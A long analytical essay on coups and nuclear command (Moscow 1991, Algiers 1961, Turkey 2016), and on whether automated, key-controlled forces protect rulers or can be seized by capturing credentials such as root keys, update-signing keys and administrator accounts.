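| About 4.40 p.m. | General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, sends for the officer in charge and tells him the lines will stay off for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knows |
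| After 5 p.m. | In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, whose division handles the president's terminal, learns that it has dropped out of the system |
| 19 August, 7.45 a.m. | A duty officer tells Boldyrev that a rock slide broke the cable |
| 8.30 a.m. | Boldyrev's superior, General Denisov, orders him to bring the terminal and its crew back to Moscow |
| By 2 p.m. | The crew leaves Gorbachev's house with the equipment |
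| 7.40 p.m. | The crew flies to Moscow in the president's own plane with the terminal, its memory erased |

Boldyrev, at the General Staff, had heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee had taken power, and he doubted the story about a rock slide. He tried to telephone his nuclear officers, but the exchange in Crimea refused to connect him. Denisov then made a call and came back with a number that would work because a deputy chairman of the KGB had approved it.

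The relief crew knew even less, because they were staying at a military holiday home without radio, television or a telephone in their rooms. When they turned up for work on the morning of the 19th, they found that their passes had been cancelled. A border guard lent them a transistor radio, and they heard on it that Gorbachev was too ill to govern. They knew this was false, since he was due to fly to Moscow that day and nobody had cancelled the flight.

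Gorbachev refused to cooperate with the plotters and never gave up his office, but the General Staff still had his terminal taken away 27 hours after the line went dead. Tsypkin blames politics rather than technology. In his view, the officers and their superiors tolerated the KGB's interference because they had learned to during decades of fear.

### Moscow: could the General Staff launch without the president?

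Boldyrev testified that nobody could command the strategic forces without the president's terminal, so disconnecting it disabled the whole command system. If he was right, the plotters had left the Soviet Union without a working nuclear deterrent.

Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor who investigated the plotters, came to almost the opposite conclusion. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* reports his finding that a strike did not need the president's approval and that the top generals and the KGB had control. By Stepankov's account, when Boldyrev heard that the president had vanished from the system, he asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. That would be odd if he thought the country had just lost its nuclear forces, though he may have expected a quick repair. Yuri Maslyukov, who oversaw the Soviet arms industry, also said that the General Staff could retaliate without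 the president.

Much of the conflict disappears if the rules for striking first and striking back were different. In September 1991 Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet specialist with 30 years' experience of these systems, told a US Senate subcommittee that the president, the defence minister and the chief of staff all had to authorize any nuclear strike except a retaliatory one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991). The reference book's chapter lists three conditions for retaliating without the president: the equipment had to confirm that contact with him was lost, sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and he had to have given permission beforehand. The plotters had brought about only the first condition.

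But the General Staff had the means to break these rules. Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, writes in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* that the General Staff physically held the unlock and launch codes and could start an attack with or without political permission. It could also fire land-based missiles by remote control from its war rooms, bypassing the crews. It had these powers because a country that wants to strike back after its president is dead needs a way to launch without him. That method will probably also work while he is alive and under house arrest. Boldyrev may well have described the normal procedure correctly, but the people who ran the system could very likely have bypassed it.

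### Moscow: did the plotters have all the codes?

The Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) reported that the plotters of that year's Soviet coup probably had every launch code. Roald Sagdeyev, a former head of the Soviet space programme, told the paper that the chief of staff could launch by combining Gorbachev's codes with Yazov's. Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* reported that the plotters had the codes for 76 hours. The introduction to *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), a collection edited by Henry Sokolski and Bruno Tertrais, still repeats the claim that the coup leaders had all three Chegets (nuclear briefcases) at some point.

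The plotters in the August 1991 Soviet coup may have held all three nuclear briefcases. Yazov had one, Moiseyev had another, and Gorbachev's ended up with the General Staff. But Gorbachev's was blank when it arrived, and Tsypkin writes that operators in Moscow had deactivated the other two after Gorbachev's dropped out of the system. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had made all three useless by changing the codes himself. He had a motive to say this, since early reports named him as a supporter of the coup. The Los Angeles Times corrected its own report a day later because nobody had established which side he was on.

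Blair believes that for three days Yazov and Moiseyev had the power to launch. He could be right even though the terminals were dead, because the codes that released the weapons were in the General Staff's war rooms, and Moiseyev ran the General Staff. But if Moiseyev was loyal to Gorbachev, the plotters controlled much less than journalists feared.

Yanaev, whom they had named acting president, apparently never got a terminal. Under the succession rules he should have received a backup, but only the military could activate one. Tsypkin finds no evidence that it did, and writes that the officers also kept Yanaev out of Kazbek. Yanaev was drunk throughout the coup, and his hands shook on television. The generals had little reason to give him a terminal when Gorbachev might be back within days.

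### Moscow: the commanders

The heads of the missile forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to disobey any launch order from the plotters. Blair told the Senate subcommittee about this agreement and said he found it "unsettling" that so much depended on the opposition of a few individuals. Pavlov testified at the same hearing that a strike needed these commanders' approval in any case. The evidence for the agreement is fairly weak because it comes from insiders who spoke after the coup had failed, when people had reason to say they had opposed it. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the air force commander, became defence minister after the coup.

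The plotters needed tanks more than missiles, and at first they got them. Yazov was the defence minister, and his orders were genuine. At 6 a.m. on 19 August he told his senior officers to raise the readiness of the armed forces. In the *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing, Shaposhnikov testified that practically everyone complied. About 5,000 troops and more than 350 tanks reinforced the Moscow garrison. General Konstantin Kobets, who led an inquiry into the commanders' conduct, testified that nobody knew what the alert was for. Crews loaded weapons on to nuclear submarines in the Arctic simply because the alert plan required it.

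The military's obedience went no further than that. Yazov's directive did not include an order to fire on civilians, and he said he wanted no bloodshed. The commander in Leningrad agreed with the city's mayor to keep his troops out. On 20 August Shaposhnikov told Yazov that the army was doing something wrong. The next morning the ministry's leadership urged Yazov to withdraw, and he agreed.

It is still unclear how much outright disobedience there was. Savranskaya (2011) writes in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* that key army units disobeyed orders and sided with the crowds defending the Russian parliament. Shaposhnikov insisted that Yazov never decided to use the army against the people. If so, the units had no order to attack, though they could have disobeyed other orders. Either way, the plotters had a defence minister, a working chain of command and hundreds of tanks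 in the capital, but never launched an assault.

On 2 September the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the nuclear weapons during the coup. "Absolutely," Gorbachev replied, according to the National Security Archive (2021), but Nunn was not reassured. Gorbachev had no means of sending an order himself, so he can only have meant that the weapons stayed under somebody's central control.

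After the coup, President Yeltsin broke up the KGB, and by 2004 the president's bodyguards and telephone lines belonged to a service that answered only to the president. Shaposhnikov had also required two signatures on military orders, his own and that of the chief of the General Staff, so that everyone could see who had issued them. But people in a service that answers only to the president can still act against him. When Yeltsin had a heart attack in 1995, the head of his security, who reportedly said "Whoever has the button has the power," took away his Cheget, the nuclear briefcase.

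### Algiers: two orders about one bomb

In April 1961 Algeria was still French, and about 480,000 French troops were there to put down a rebellion. President Charles de Gaulle had begun to speak of a sovereign Algerian state. On the night of 21 April four generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers to stop him. They announced on the radio that the army had taken control of "Algeria and the Sahara" (Vaïsse 2021, *The Algiers Putsch*).

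At a base near Reggan, in the Sahara, France was preparing its fourth nuclear test. In the 2013 collection, Tertrais describes a tangled chain of command. The test unit, under General Jean Thiry, answered to Paris, but the base answered to the army's Sahara command for security and received its supplies through Algiers.

The engineers had postponed the test to 1 May because the device wasn't ready. On 22 April de Gaulle ordered them to bring it forward. Challe, who knew Thiry from the air force, telephoned and asked him not to set off his little bomb but to "keep it for us". The next day the Sahara commander went over to the rebels, and his headquarters told the base to obey Challe. Thiry now had orders to test from the president and orders to wait from his regional headquarters, and both came from people he recognised. He hesitated for about a day. An engineer who was there suspected that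 he used a bad wind forecast as an excuse to wait and see who would win.

At 3 a.m. on 25 April the base cut its link to Algiers, and at 6.05 a.m. Thiry's team exploded the device. It yielded roughly one kiloton, though the designers had expected between six and 18. Nobody at the base knew that the generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier.

Tertrais concludes that de Gaulle had the bomb set off mainly to show the army, the public and the world that he was still in charge. Three men who had worked closely with de Gaulle said so in interviews, and he could have had the device destroyed at once if he had feared its capture. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) traces the best-known account, that France set off the bomb to keep the rebels from capturing it, to a two-page article from 1968 that relied largely on one anonymous participant.

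Fear of capture did affect people at the base, where some of the soldiers openly sympathised with the revolt. The technical director sent off a heavily guarded convoy with nothing in it, while an engineer drove the core of the bomb 50 kilometres to the test tower in his own Citroën 2CV. (Later retellings have him driving a complete bomb all the way from the port of Algiers, according to Jadaliyya's *An Atomic "Adventure" in Empire* (2022).)

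Tertrais found no evidence that the generals had planned to seize the device. Seizing it would have meant flying perhaps 1,000 men about 1,000 miles south when they needed every regiment on the coast. The device would also have been hard to use as a weapon, because the equipment that assembled it was built into the test tower, but it might still have given them something to bargain with.

None of this decided the outcome of the revolt. Challe could count on about 25,000 men, roughly one in twenty of the French troops in Algeria. On 23 April de Gaulle broadcast an appeal to the nation, which conscripts in Algeria heard on transistor radios, whatever their officers thought. The rebels held the headquarters in Algiers and, through the Sahara command, had a formal claim on the test site, but most of the army did not join them. Military personnel at Reggan held the key that started the assembly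 mechanism, so in practice the choice was Thiry's.

### Turkey: false orders through a genuine channel

On the evening of 15 July 2016, officers seized the Turkish General Staff's headquarters in Ankara and took its chief, General Hulusi Akar, prisoner. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States, who denied any part in it. The plotters then sent their orders through the armed forces' own electronic message system. Hürriyet Daily News' *The moment the coup attempt started to foil* (2017) gives the times:

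- At 9.28 p.m. a list of appointments promoted new people into posts that were already full.
- At 9.53 p.m. a second message told each unit what to do.
- At 10.21 p.m. a third declared martial law and required every unit to apply it at once.

Brigadier General Mehmet Partigöç, who ran a personnel department at headquarters, signed these directives. The messages were authentic in a narrow sense, since a real officer sent them through a real system. But they carried the highest urgency level, "Thunderbolt", which units understood to mean that an order came from the chief of the General Staff or on his behalf. Partigöç was not entitled to use that level after working hours. The messages also used the title of chairman of a "Council of Peace at Home", without a name or rank.

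General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, was the first commander to notice that something was wrong. When he couldn't reach Akar or Akar's deputy, he told units not to obey the orders. An unnamed senior official told the newspaper that without the mistake, many units might have believed the orders, at least at first. This is a guess, and tanks on a bridge would have made Dündar suspicious anyway.

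The message system had a rule about who could send what, but it delivered Partigöç's orders anyway, and a person had to catch the violation. If software had enforced the rule, the plotters would have needed Akar's own credential, which they could have tried to get from him because they were holding him captive.

The plotters tried to use Gen. Hulusi Akar. In *Translated Testimony of Gen. Hulusi Akar*, a leaked statement to prosecutors published by Amsterdam (2016), Akar says that his own aide threatened to shoot him and that the plotters asked him to sign their declaration and read it on television, which he refused to do. Some of the accused dispute his account. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an exile advocacy group, one of them claims Akar was issuing orders from the air base where he was supposedly a hostage.

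Akar's statement also describes the reverse problem, a valid order that was disobeyed. Early that evening, after a warning from the intelligence service, he had ordered all military aircraft in Turkey to land and stay on the ground, and had sent a general to keep the tanks in their barracks. These orders came from the rightful chief through the proper channels, hours before the plotters sent theirs. Pilots in the plot took off anyway and bombed the parliament.

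The plotters communicated with each other on a commercial messaging app. Bellingcat's *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (2016) shows officers in Istanbul reporting which regiment had set off and whether the staff of a building they had entered were following orders. Members told each other not to return calls from superiors outside the plot and to ignore orders to lay down their arms, according to the pro-government Daily Sabah's *Coup plotters' messages shed light on a dark night* (2016). They also wanted Dündar captured immediately. The private channel protected them from genuine orders to stop, but it reached only people who had already joined.

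Yeni Şafak's *Occupation of TRT* (2016) reports that about 300 soldiers occupied the state broadcaster TRT in Ankara just as the prime minister wanted to speak on it. They forced a newsreader to announce that they had taken power. But the prime minister spoke on television elsewhere and called the events a coup attempt at 11.05 p.m., according to a timeline from the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs. At 12.26 a.m. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who was on holiday on the coast, appeared on the private channel CNN Türk by mobile phone video call and asked people to go out into the streets. Dündar told him that Istanbul's airport was safe, and Erdoğan flew there and spoke to the crowd.

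Akar watched this on television with his captors. He told prosecutors that they grew more and more demoralised, and that the president's appeal from the airport seemed to destroy their last hopes. He may have exaggerated, since he was a loyal general describing his president three days after a coup. But by about nine in the morning the plotters handed him a phone so that he could call the prime minister, even though they still had the air base, armed men and Akar himself, the chief of the General Staff, in the next room.

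## Whether holding the keys protects a ruler

The Turkish plotters failed largely because officers elsewhere judged for themselves whom to obey. That habit helped to save President Erdoğan, but it has brought down a great many other rulers, and some of them would surely have preferred an army that doesn't judge. The case for one takes four lines:

1. To remove a ruler by force, plotters need armed subordinates who will follow them.
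2. An automated force acts only on authenticated orders.
3. Only the ruler can authenticate orders.
4. So subordinates cannot turn the force on the ruler.

If the conclusion is true, it means only that the ruler's drones won't attack him. They might still fail to defend him, and somebody might attack him by other means.

### How autocrats lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed 205, or 68 per cent, of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign powers 16. Coups account for a smaller share of regime collapses, because one general often replaces another and the regime survives. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, who classified 280 autocratic regimes between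 1946 and 2010 for *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), attribute roughly a third of the collapses to coups. Coups were more common in the 1960s and 1970s than they have been since, so both figures probably overstate today's risk.

Svolik counts any removal by insiders, whether or not they used military force, so his figure is weaker support for premise 1 than it first seems. In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues called him back to Moscow from a holiday on the Black Sea. The head of the KGB, who was in the plot, met him at the airport and, by his own later account, had already changed the guards at Khrushchev's house. The party leadership spent two days criticising Khrushchev, and he agreed to retire. Premise 1 still holds, because the plotters needed the guards. But they needed very few armed people, and most of the Soviet army played no part.

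Premise 1 is also the source of the guardianship dilemma. In the usual account, a ruler keeps his army weak so that it can't depose him, and builds it up only when a dangerous enemy leaves him no choice. Jack Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) revises this account with a game-theoretic model in which a ruler chooses between a competent, professional army and a less capable one tied to him personally. When a mass movement threatens him, the army can fight for him, seize power itself or stand aside. Paine argues that rulers fear professional armies mainly because such armies might stand aside. Their generals can expect to keep their jobs under the next government, so they have little reason to fight for the current one.

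Egypt in 2011 fits this fairly well. The army announced that it would not use force against the crowds, President Mubarak fell, and the generals took over the country. One case can't show how common the motive is, and a model only shows what follows if generals think this way. But if Paine is right, automation offers a ruler more than protection from coups, because a drone won't stand aside in the hope of a career under the next government.

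### Guards to watch the guards

Rulers have dealt with the dilemma for centuries by setting armed forces against each other. This is one form of coup-proofing, organising a state so that a small group can't seize it. James Quinlivan's article *Coup-Proofing* (1999) compares Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. All three put relatives or members of a trusted sect or tribe in the posts that mattered most for a coup, kept a second army alongside the regular one, and ran several security agencies that spied on the soldiers and on each other. The second army only had to handle the regular units that could reach the capital in time to affect a coup, not beat the whole regular army.

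A ruler could therefore get much of the benefit of automation from a few hundred machines around his palace, without automating the border troops.

*Preventing Coups d'État* (Erica De Bruin, 2018) tests whether rival armed forces protect rulers, using data on the security forces of 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. Coup attempts failed more often where a ruler had armed forces outside the military's command. But rival forces did not clearly deter attempts, and attempts were more likely in the year after a ruler created a new one. Officers seem to prefer to act before the new force is ready. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a ruler who suspects a plot has a reason to create a new force.

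Foreign patrons can also help a ruler stay in power. Casey (2020), in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, studied every autocracy that was a client of a great power between 1946 and 2010, and found that Soviet sponsorship lowered a regime's risk of collapse, while American, French and British sponsorship had no association with survival. Casey argues that this is because Moscow imposed effective methods of coup prevention on its clients and the Western powers didn't. Moscow's clients may also have been sturdier to begin with, because many had disciplined ruling parties.

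China still relies on rivalry between agencies. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, reports Minxin Pei's argument that the party keeps several security and intelligence organs partly to avoid depending on any one of them for information. This takes a lot of people and fits badly with the centralized system the party is now building. According to Weber, one pair of screens can already cover more than a fifth of the population, and a national command centre is due to follow. The centre would give top leaders information before local officials could soften it, but could also leave them with fewer independent accounts to compare. Centralizing command creates the same problem, because if every machine obeys one key, the ruler has no second force to send against the first.

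### Officers watch each other, and machines check the key

For *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh compiled a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed people who had taken part in Ghana's successful and failed coups. Attempts by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and attempts from the lowest ranks less than a third. Singh thinks this is because generals can call meetings and control what other officers hear, so they can more easily make success look inevitable. Generals also command more troops, which could produce the same pattern, but in his case studies fighting rarely decided the outcome.

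A calculation with invented numbers shows why expectations can outweigh loyalty. Suppose an officer loses 10 points for backing the losing side (through a court martial, say) and 1 point for backing the side he likes less. He puts the plotters' chance of winning at q and is too junior to change it.

- If he prefers the ruler, staying loyal has an expected cost of 10q, and joining the plot costs 10(1 − q) + 1. He joins once q is above 55 per cent.
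- If he prefers the plotters, staying loyal costs 10q + 1, and joining costs 10(1 − q). He joins once q is above 45 per cent.

So his political views matter only if the contest looks nearly even. Otherwise he backs whoever he expects to win, and the plotters need to raise q, for example by sounding confident on the radio.

None of this works on a drone that only checks signatures, because its software contains no q. Even if plotters occupy every broadcaster in the country, a drone that accepts only the ruler's signature will reject their orders. It also won't stall, as General Thiry may have done at Reggan by waiting a day and blaming the wind.

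The effect on the remaining human officers may matter more. If they all know that several hundred armed drones near the palace will obey the ruler whatever happens, they start with a lower q. Even an officer who loathes the ruler will then stay loyal, because he expects the others to stay loyal too. On Singh's theory, a fairly small automated force could keep a much larger human army loyal without firing a shot. This is probably a ruler's best argument for command keys.

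It does require the officers to believe that the drones work and that the ruler still has his key. Plotters would therefore try to undermine those beliefs. They could announce that the ruler is dead or that they now have the key, and nobody in a barracks across town could check. If neither side got an order to the drones, the drones would do nothing, and q would again depend on rumour.

### The people who keep the machines running

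Premise 2 is about software, but machines also need people to charge, arm, move and repair them. Suppose a ruler wants to keep 100 drones flying around his palace for a 12-hour night, and each battery lasts 40 minutes. Each drone needs 18 batteries, so the crew has to fit 1,800. At two minutes each, that takes 60 hours of work, or five people working all night without a break. If the five walk out, the last drone lands within 40 minutes, without anyone having to forge an order or steal a key.

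Docking stations that recharge drones automatically would make those five people unnecessary. The ruler would then depend on whoever repairs the stations, which might give him days instead of minutes. The extra time would help him because many coups are over within a day or two.

Engineers are harder to do without. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) summarises an essay he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. They call the people who build, maintain and retrain an autocrat's AI "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guards, who eventually auctioned the empire. A ruler usually can't evaluate their work. The engineers decide which threats the system flags and how it presents them, and they could delay an alert by a few hours while a rival marched on the capital. They may also be able to change the software so that the machines no longer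 obey only the ruler's key, which would make premise 2 false without any visible sign.

No engineer is known to have brought down a ruler this way, so the evidence is indirect. Gunitsky points to Russia, where technology workers began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Kremlin clearly thought they were hard to replace, and responded with tax breaks for their firms, subsidised mortgages and exemptions from conscription. But a labour shortage explains these benefits about as well as fear of betrayal does, and most of the people who got a subsidised mortgage had no access to anything the president depends on.

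Paine's argument about professional armies applies quite well to engineers. A good engineer can expect to find work under the next government or abroad, and so has little reason to take risks for the current ruler. The ruler could hire loyal but less skilled engineers, but then he would have worse drones.

Most autocracies can't build the best AI and will have to rent it. Gunitsky notes that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the United Arab Emirates' giant data centre in Abu Dhabi, and that in June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler whose police dispatcher ran on a rented model could lose access to that model in the same way, even if he still held the key.

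But depending on foreigners also has advantages for a ruler. Byzantine emperors hired Scandinavians as guards, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor's company half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down revolts. Foreigners have no local faction and can't easily take the throne, so they are much more likely to leave than to plot against him.

### A ruler has to sleep

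Premise 3 is false for any ruler who governs a large country. In the earlier example, approving every order for 600 police drones would take him almost 17 hours a day, so he has to let other people sign orders. A weaker and more plausible version is that only the ruler can order the machines to fire or to enter the area around his palace.

That version leads to a weaker conclusion, because a palace coup needs few of the powers the ruler has kept for himself. The general in the earlier example could order patrols, filming and roadblocks anywhere in the capital. With those powers she could find the half-dozen people who might organise resistance and close the roads until morning, and her drones wouldn't have to hurt anybody. The ruler can limit this by dividing the capital's districts among several generals, but then no single general can deal with a riot that spreads from one district to another.

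A ruler who keeps more powers for himself creates a different weakness, because when he is cut off, nobody can give the orders that only he can sign. In August 1991 the plotters isolated Gorbachev by cutting his telephone lines and did not need his guards to join them. If a ruler in his position had reserved the power to authorize weapons fire for himself, neither he nor anyone loyal to him could have ordered a rescue.

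A standing order for drones to defend the palace against any armed stranger would not cover a ruler's own guards, who are the people best placed to detain him. In October 1976, four weeks after Mao Zedong died, the unit that guarded China's leaders arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies, who were among the leaders it guarded. A drone outside would have detected only the regular guards at their posts.

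The ruler might also replace his bodyguards with robots. That would make him somewhat safer, since fewer armed people would be near him. But technicians, doctors and cooks would still come and go, and he would want someone in the building who could switch off a faulty robot.

### Seeing and enforcing

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, makes a more general objection. AI lets autocrats see more than ever before, but they still rely on henchmen to carry out coercion, and those henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. If this is right, the force described in premise 2 hardly exists, because a human being still decides whether to act on a machine's alert.

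When Weber wrote in October 2025, Chinese police robots could point out suspicious behaviour but not arrest anyone, under the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Similarly, Pei thinks the party's millions of informers have done more to suppress dissent than cameras or AI, because intimidation works best in person.

But software can already carry out some punishments without a henchman, such as stopping someone's train ticket from working. Weber describes a Lenovo system, first introduced in the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang, that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, though people still set its goals and approve important decisions. In his hypothetical example, an officer tells such a system to prevent a protest from recurring. The system identifies everyone who took part and bars them from public transport for two days, and officials step in only if something unusual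 happens. Lian's objection still holds for arrests, raids and shooting, which are what a ruler needs during a coup.

Gunitsky describes two answers that a ruler could give: watch the henchmen more closely or replace them.

A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 because the officials it monitored objected. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats with AI to find and remove bureaucrats who leak or stall, unless democracies create new legal protections. The Zero Trust case suggests that such bureaucrats can sometimes get the AI withdrawn first, though a ruler who feared for his life would probably push harder to keep it than one trying to reduce embezzlement.

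Plotters are also much rarer than embezzlers, which makes them harder to find. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, which Lian wrote with Anastasopoulos, explains that any system that predicts who is dangerous has to set a threshold. A low threshold flags innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats. Suppose 20 of 10,000 officers are plotting. A sensitive detector that catches 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else would flag 18 plotters and about 200 loyal officers. A stricter one that catches half the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would flag about ten of each and miss ten plotters. If the ruler arrests everyone flagged by the first detector, he gives about 200 loyal officers and their friends a good reason to join the next plot.

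Replacing henchmen with AI removes their opportunities to shirk. *Law-Following AI* warns that government AI agents may follow unlawful orders much more readily than human employees, unless their designers build them to obey the law. If machines could make arrests, Lian's objection would no longer apply to arresting officers, but it would still apply to the engineers.

Disloyalty would affect an automated force differently, though. Suppose each person has a 5 per cent chance of quietly refusing to do his job on the night of a coup. In a human force of 10,000, about 500 refuse and 9,500 carry on. If 20 engineers run an automated force and any one of them can stop it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 per cent. The ruler avoids a small, predictable loss but runs a large risk of losing the whole force at once. Twenty people are much easier to pay well and watch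 than 10,000, and he can also reduce the risk by making sure no single engineer can shut the system down. But to do that he has to know which controls each engineer can reach, and he would probably have to rely on an engineer to tell him.

### Three forces and four threats

How much the keys protect a ruler depends on how much of the force is automated and what the ruler fears. The three forces below are hypothetical, and each guards a capital city. The third includes machines that can make arrests and handle crowds, a capability no government has demonstrated.

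| Threat | 10,000 people, 200 machines | 4,000 people, 3,000 machines | 300 people, 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutiny by soldiers or police | Keys hardly help | Help a good deal, until the machines need servicing | Help a great deal, but technicians can strike |
| Palace coup | Hardly help | Help if officers believe the ruler still has his key | Help until somebody detains him |
| Assassination | Don't help | Don't help | May deter a killer who wants power |
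| Popular revolt | Hardly help | Help somewhat | Could help a great deal |

Keys protect a ruler most against mutiny. In the mostly human force, they only stop mutineers from using 200 drones, which the mutineers could do without. In the almost fully automated force, there are hardly any soldiers to mutiny. The mixed force is harder to judge, because 4,000 people with rifles could do a lot of damage to machines on the ground.

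A ruler in a single-party state has more reason to fear a palace coup than any other threat. Automation makes officers outside the plot less likely to join, for the reasons Singh's theory suggests, but it also makes the ruler a more valuable target, because the whole defence depends on his being free to sign orders. Plotters who once had to win over a garrison can concentrate on a few guards and a telephone line.

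Holding the keys cannot physically stop an assassin. On 26 October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot President Park Chung-hee dead over dinner. Kim then went to army headquarters, where officers arrested him within hours. He did not gain control of the army by killing Park. Similarly, killing a ruler would not by itself give anyone control of a force that obeyed the ruler's key. This might discourage a minister who wanted power, but not someone who only wanted the ruler dead.

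The evidence is thinnest on popular revolt. Weber argues that no number of robots, drones and cameras could contain the unrest if the party failed to deliver prosperity. He cites the protests against covid lockdowns in November 2022, and the tens of thousands of students who cycled 65 kilometres through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng in 2024. The authorities had watched the rides for weeks and were still taken by surprise. These episodes show that surveillance can fail to prevent a crowd from gathering, but not whether armed machines could disperse one, because the machines had no weapons. Paine's reasoning suggests that armed machines might succeed where an army would stand aside, and a ruler willing to let them shoot would no longer depend on conscripts to do it. But machines can't make people go to work, so a general strike might still bring him down.

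A ruler who has the first force and wants the third must pass through the second. De Bruin's results suggest that the transition would be the most dangerous period for him, because the officers he plans to replace would see the machines arriving while they still commanded most of the soldiers.

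## Whether capturing a few credentials captures the whole force

A ruler who gets through the transition commands 10,000 machines that obey his key, and everyone who wants his job now wants the key as well. The case that this leaves him in more danger than an ordinary army would runs as follows:

1. A uniform automated force accepts a small set of credentials.
2. The machines obey whoever holds them, at once and everywhere.
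3. The captor can replace the keys and lock the old ruler out.
4. So capturing the set captures the state's force.

Capturing a few credentials doesn't capture a human army. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the plotters held General Akar prisoner in Ankara all night, but the First Army's commander still told units to ignore the plotters' orders. If that army had consisted of drones that accepted Akar's key, the plotters could have taken control of it by stealing the key, without capturing him.

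Line 4 is too strong wherever people still make up most of the force. Plotters who capture 200 drones have not captured the state's force if 10,000 police officers remain. But they need to control only enough of it to keep the rest from intervening, so the first three lines matter even in a country that has automated only the units around the palace.

### Other credentials that command the force

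The ruler's own key is the obvious target and probably the best guarded. An attacker can do as much damage with any of several other credentials, held by people who may never have met the ruler.

| Credential | What its holder could make the force do | Stop it doing | Keep it from seeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | Obey commanders he appoints | Obey anyone else | Nothing directly |
| Key that signs software and model updates | Anything the hardware can do | Taking off, or accepting the ruler's key | One regiment's lorries, or one face |
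| Identity directory | Treat a plotter as a general | Accept the real general | Who is really giving the orders |
| Administrator accounts | Whatever the control console allows | Work at all, if the console can erase machines | Alerts and log entries that he deletes |
| Control of communications | Nothing, if orders need a signature | Receive orders, including an order to stop | Warnings from anywhere else |

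Whoever holds the root key can appoint and dismiss commanders, and so needs no other credential. But if plotters copy the key, the ruler still has it too, and the outcome in line 3 depends on who acts first. Suppose 540 of 600 drones are in radio contact when the plotters order them to accept a new root key and forget the old one. The plotters gain control of those 540 within seconds, and the other 60 will obey whichever side reaches them first. If the ruler had known about the theft, he could have sent the same kind of order the day before. Where the maker has burned the root key into the chip, neither side can lock the other out, and the drones will follow contradictory orders as they arrive.

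Someone who can sign updates doesn't have to send orders, because he can replace the program that checks them. A volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front came close to losing control of its update channel in July 2025. The group modifies the software of Chinese DJI quadcopters for use in the war, and hundreds of service centres install its version from laptops connected to its servers. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network* explains that intruders got into the servers, put a false message on the laptops and switched the servers off. The developers say they checked the software and found no changes. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that, by the developers' count, about 200,000 drones already carried it.

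Even a poisoned version would have spread slowly, because drones had to be taken to a service centre to get it, and Shakirov estimates that the centres were converting only about 500 a day. An army that updates its drones by radio does not have this protection.

An identity directory lists each person's post and accounts. Camera networks and most office systems check one whenever somebody logs in. A plotter who can edit the directory can attach a general's rank to his own account and close hers, without needing to steal her password.

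Administrator accounts are better suited to disabling a force than to directing it. On 11 March 2026 intruders got into the computer systems of Stryker, an American medical technology company. They apparently reached the console that manages employees' devices and reset them with its ordinary remote-wipe command, without malicious software, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. The attackers claimed to have wiped 200,000 devices, but they had reason to inflate the number. HIPAA Journal cites an anonymous source who said they used one administrator account to create another with the widest powers. A week after the attack, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval before anyone can wipe devices.

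Plotters would have to give a stream of sensible orders to direct 600 drones through a coup, but only one order to ground them. Line 2 is therefore much easier to defend as a claim about switching a force off than as one about directing it. Switching the force off may be enough for plotters who have their own soldiers.

Control of communications works in a similar way. In February 2026 SpaceX began switching off every Starlink satellite terminal in Ukraine that was not on a Ukrainian list, because Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals to relay drone video and guide attack drones. Kolomychenko (2026) predicted in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* that the troops would face inconvenience and slower coordination but no collapse of command, since they still had radios and fibre-optic cables. The Insider's *No connection* reports that Ukraine then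 retook more than 200 square kilometres in its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. Both accounts could be right if Russian commanders could still reach their units but had lost much of their live video, though the cut-off was probably not the only reason for the Ukrainian advance.

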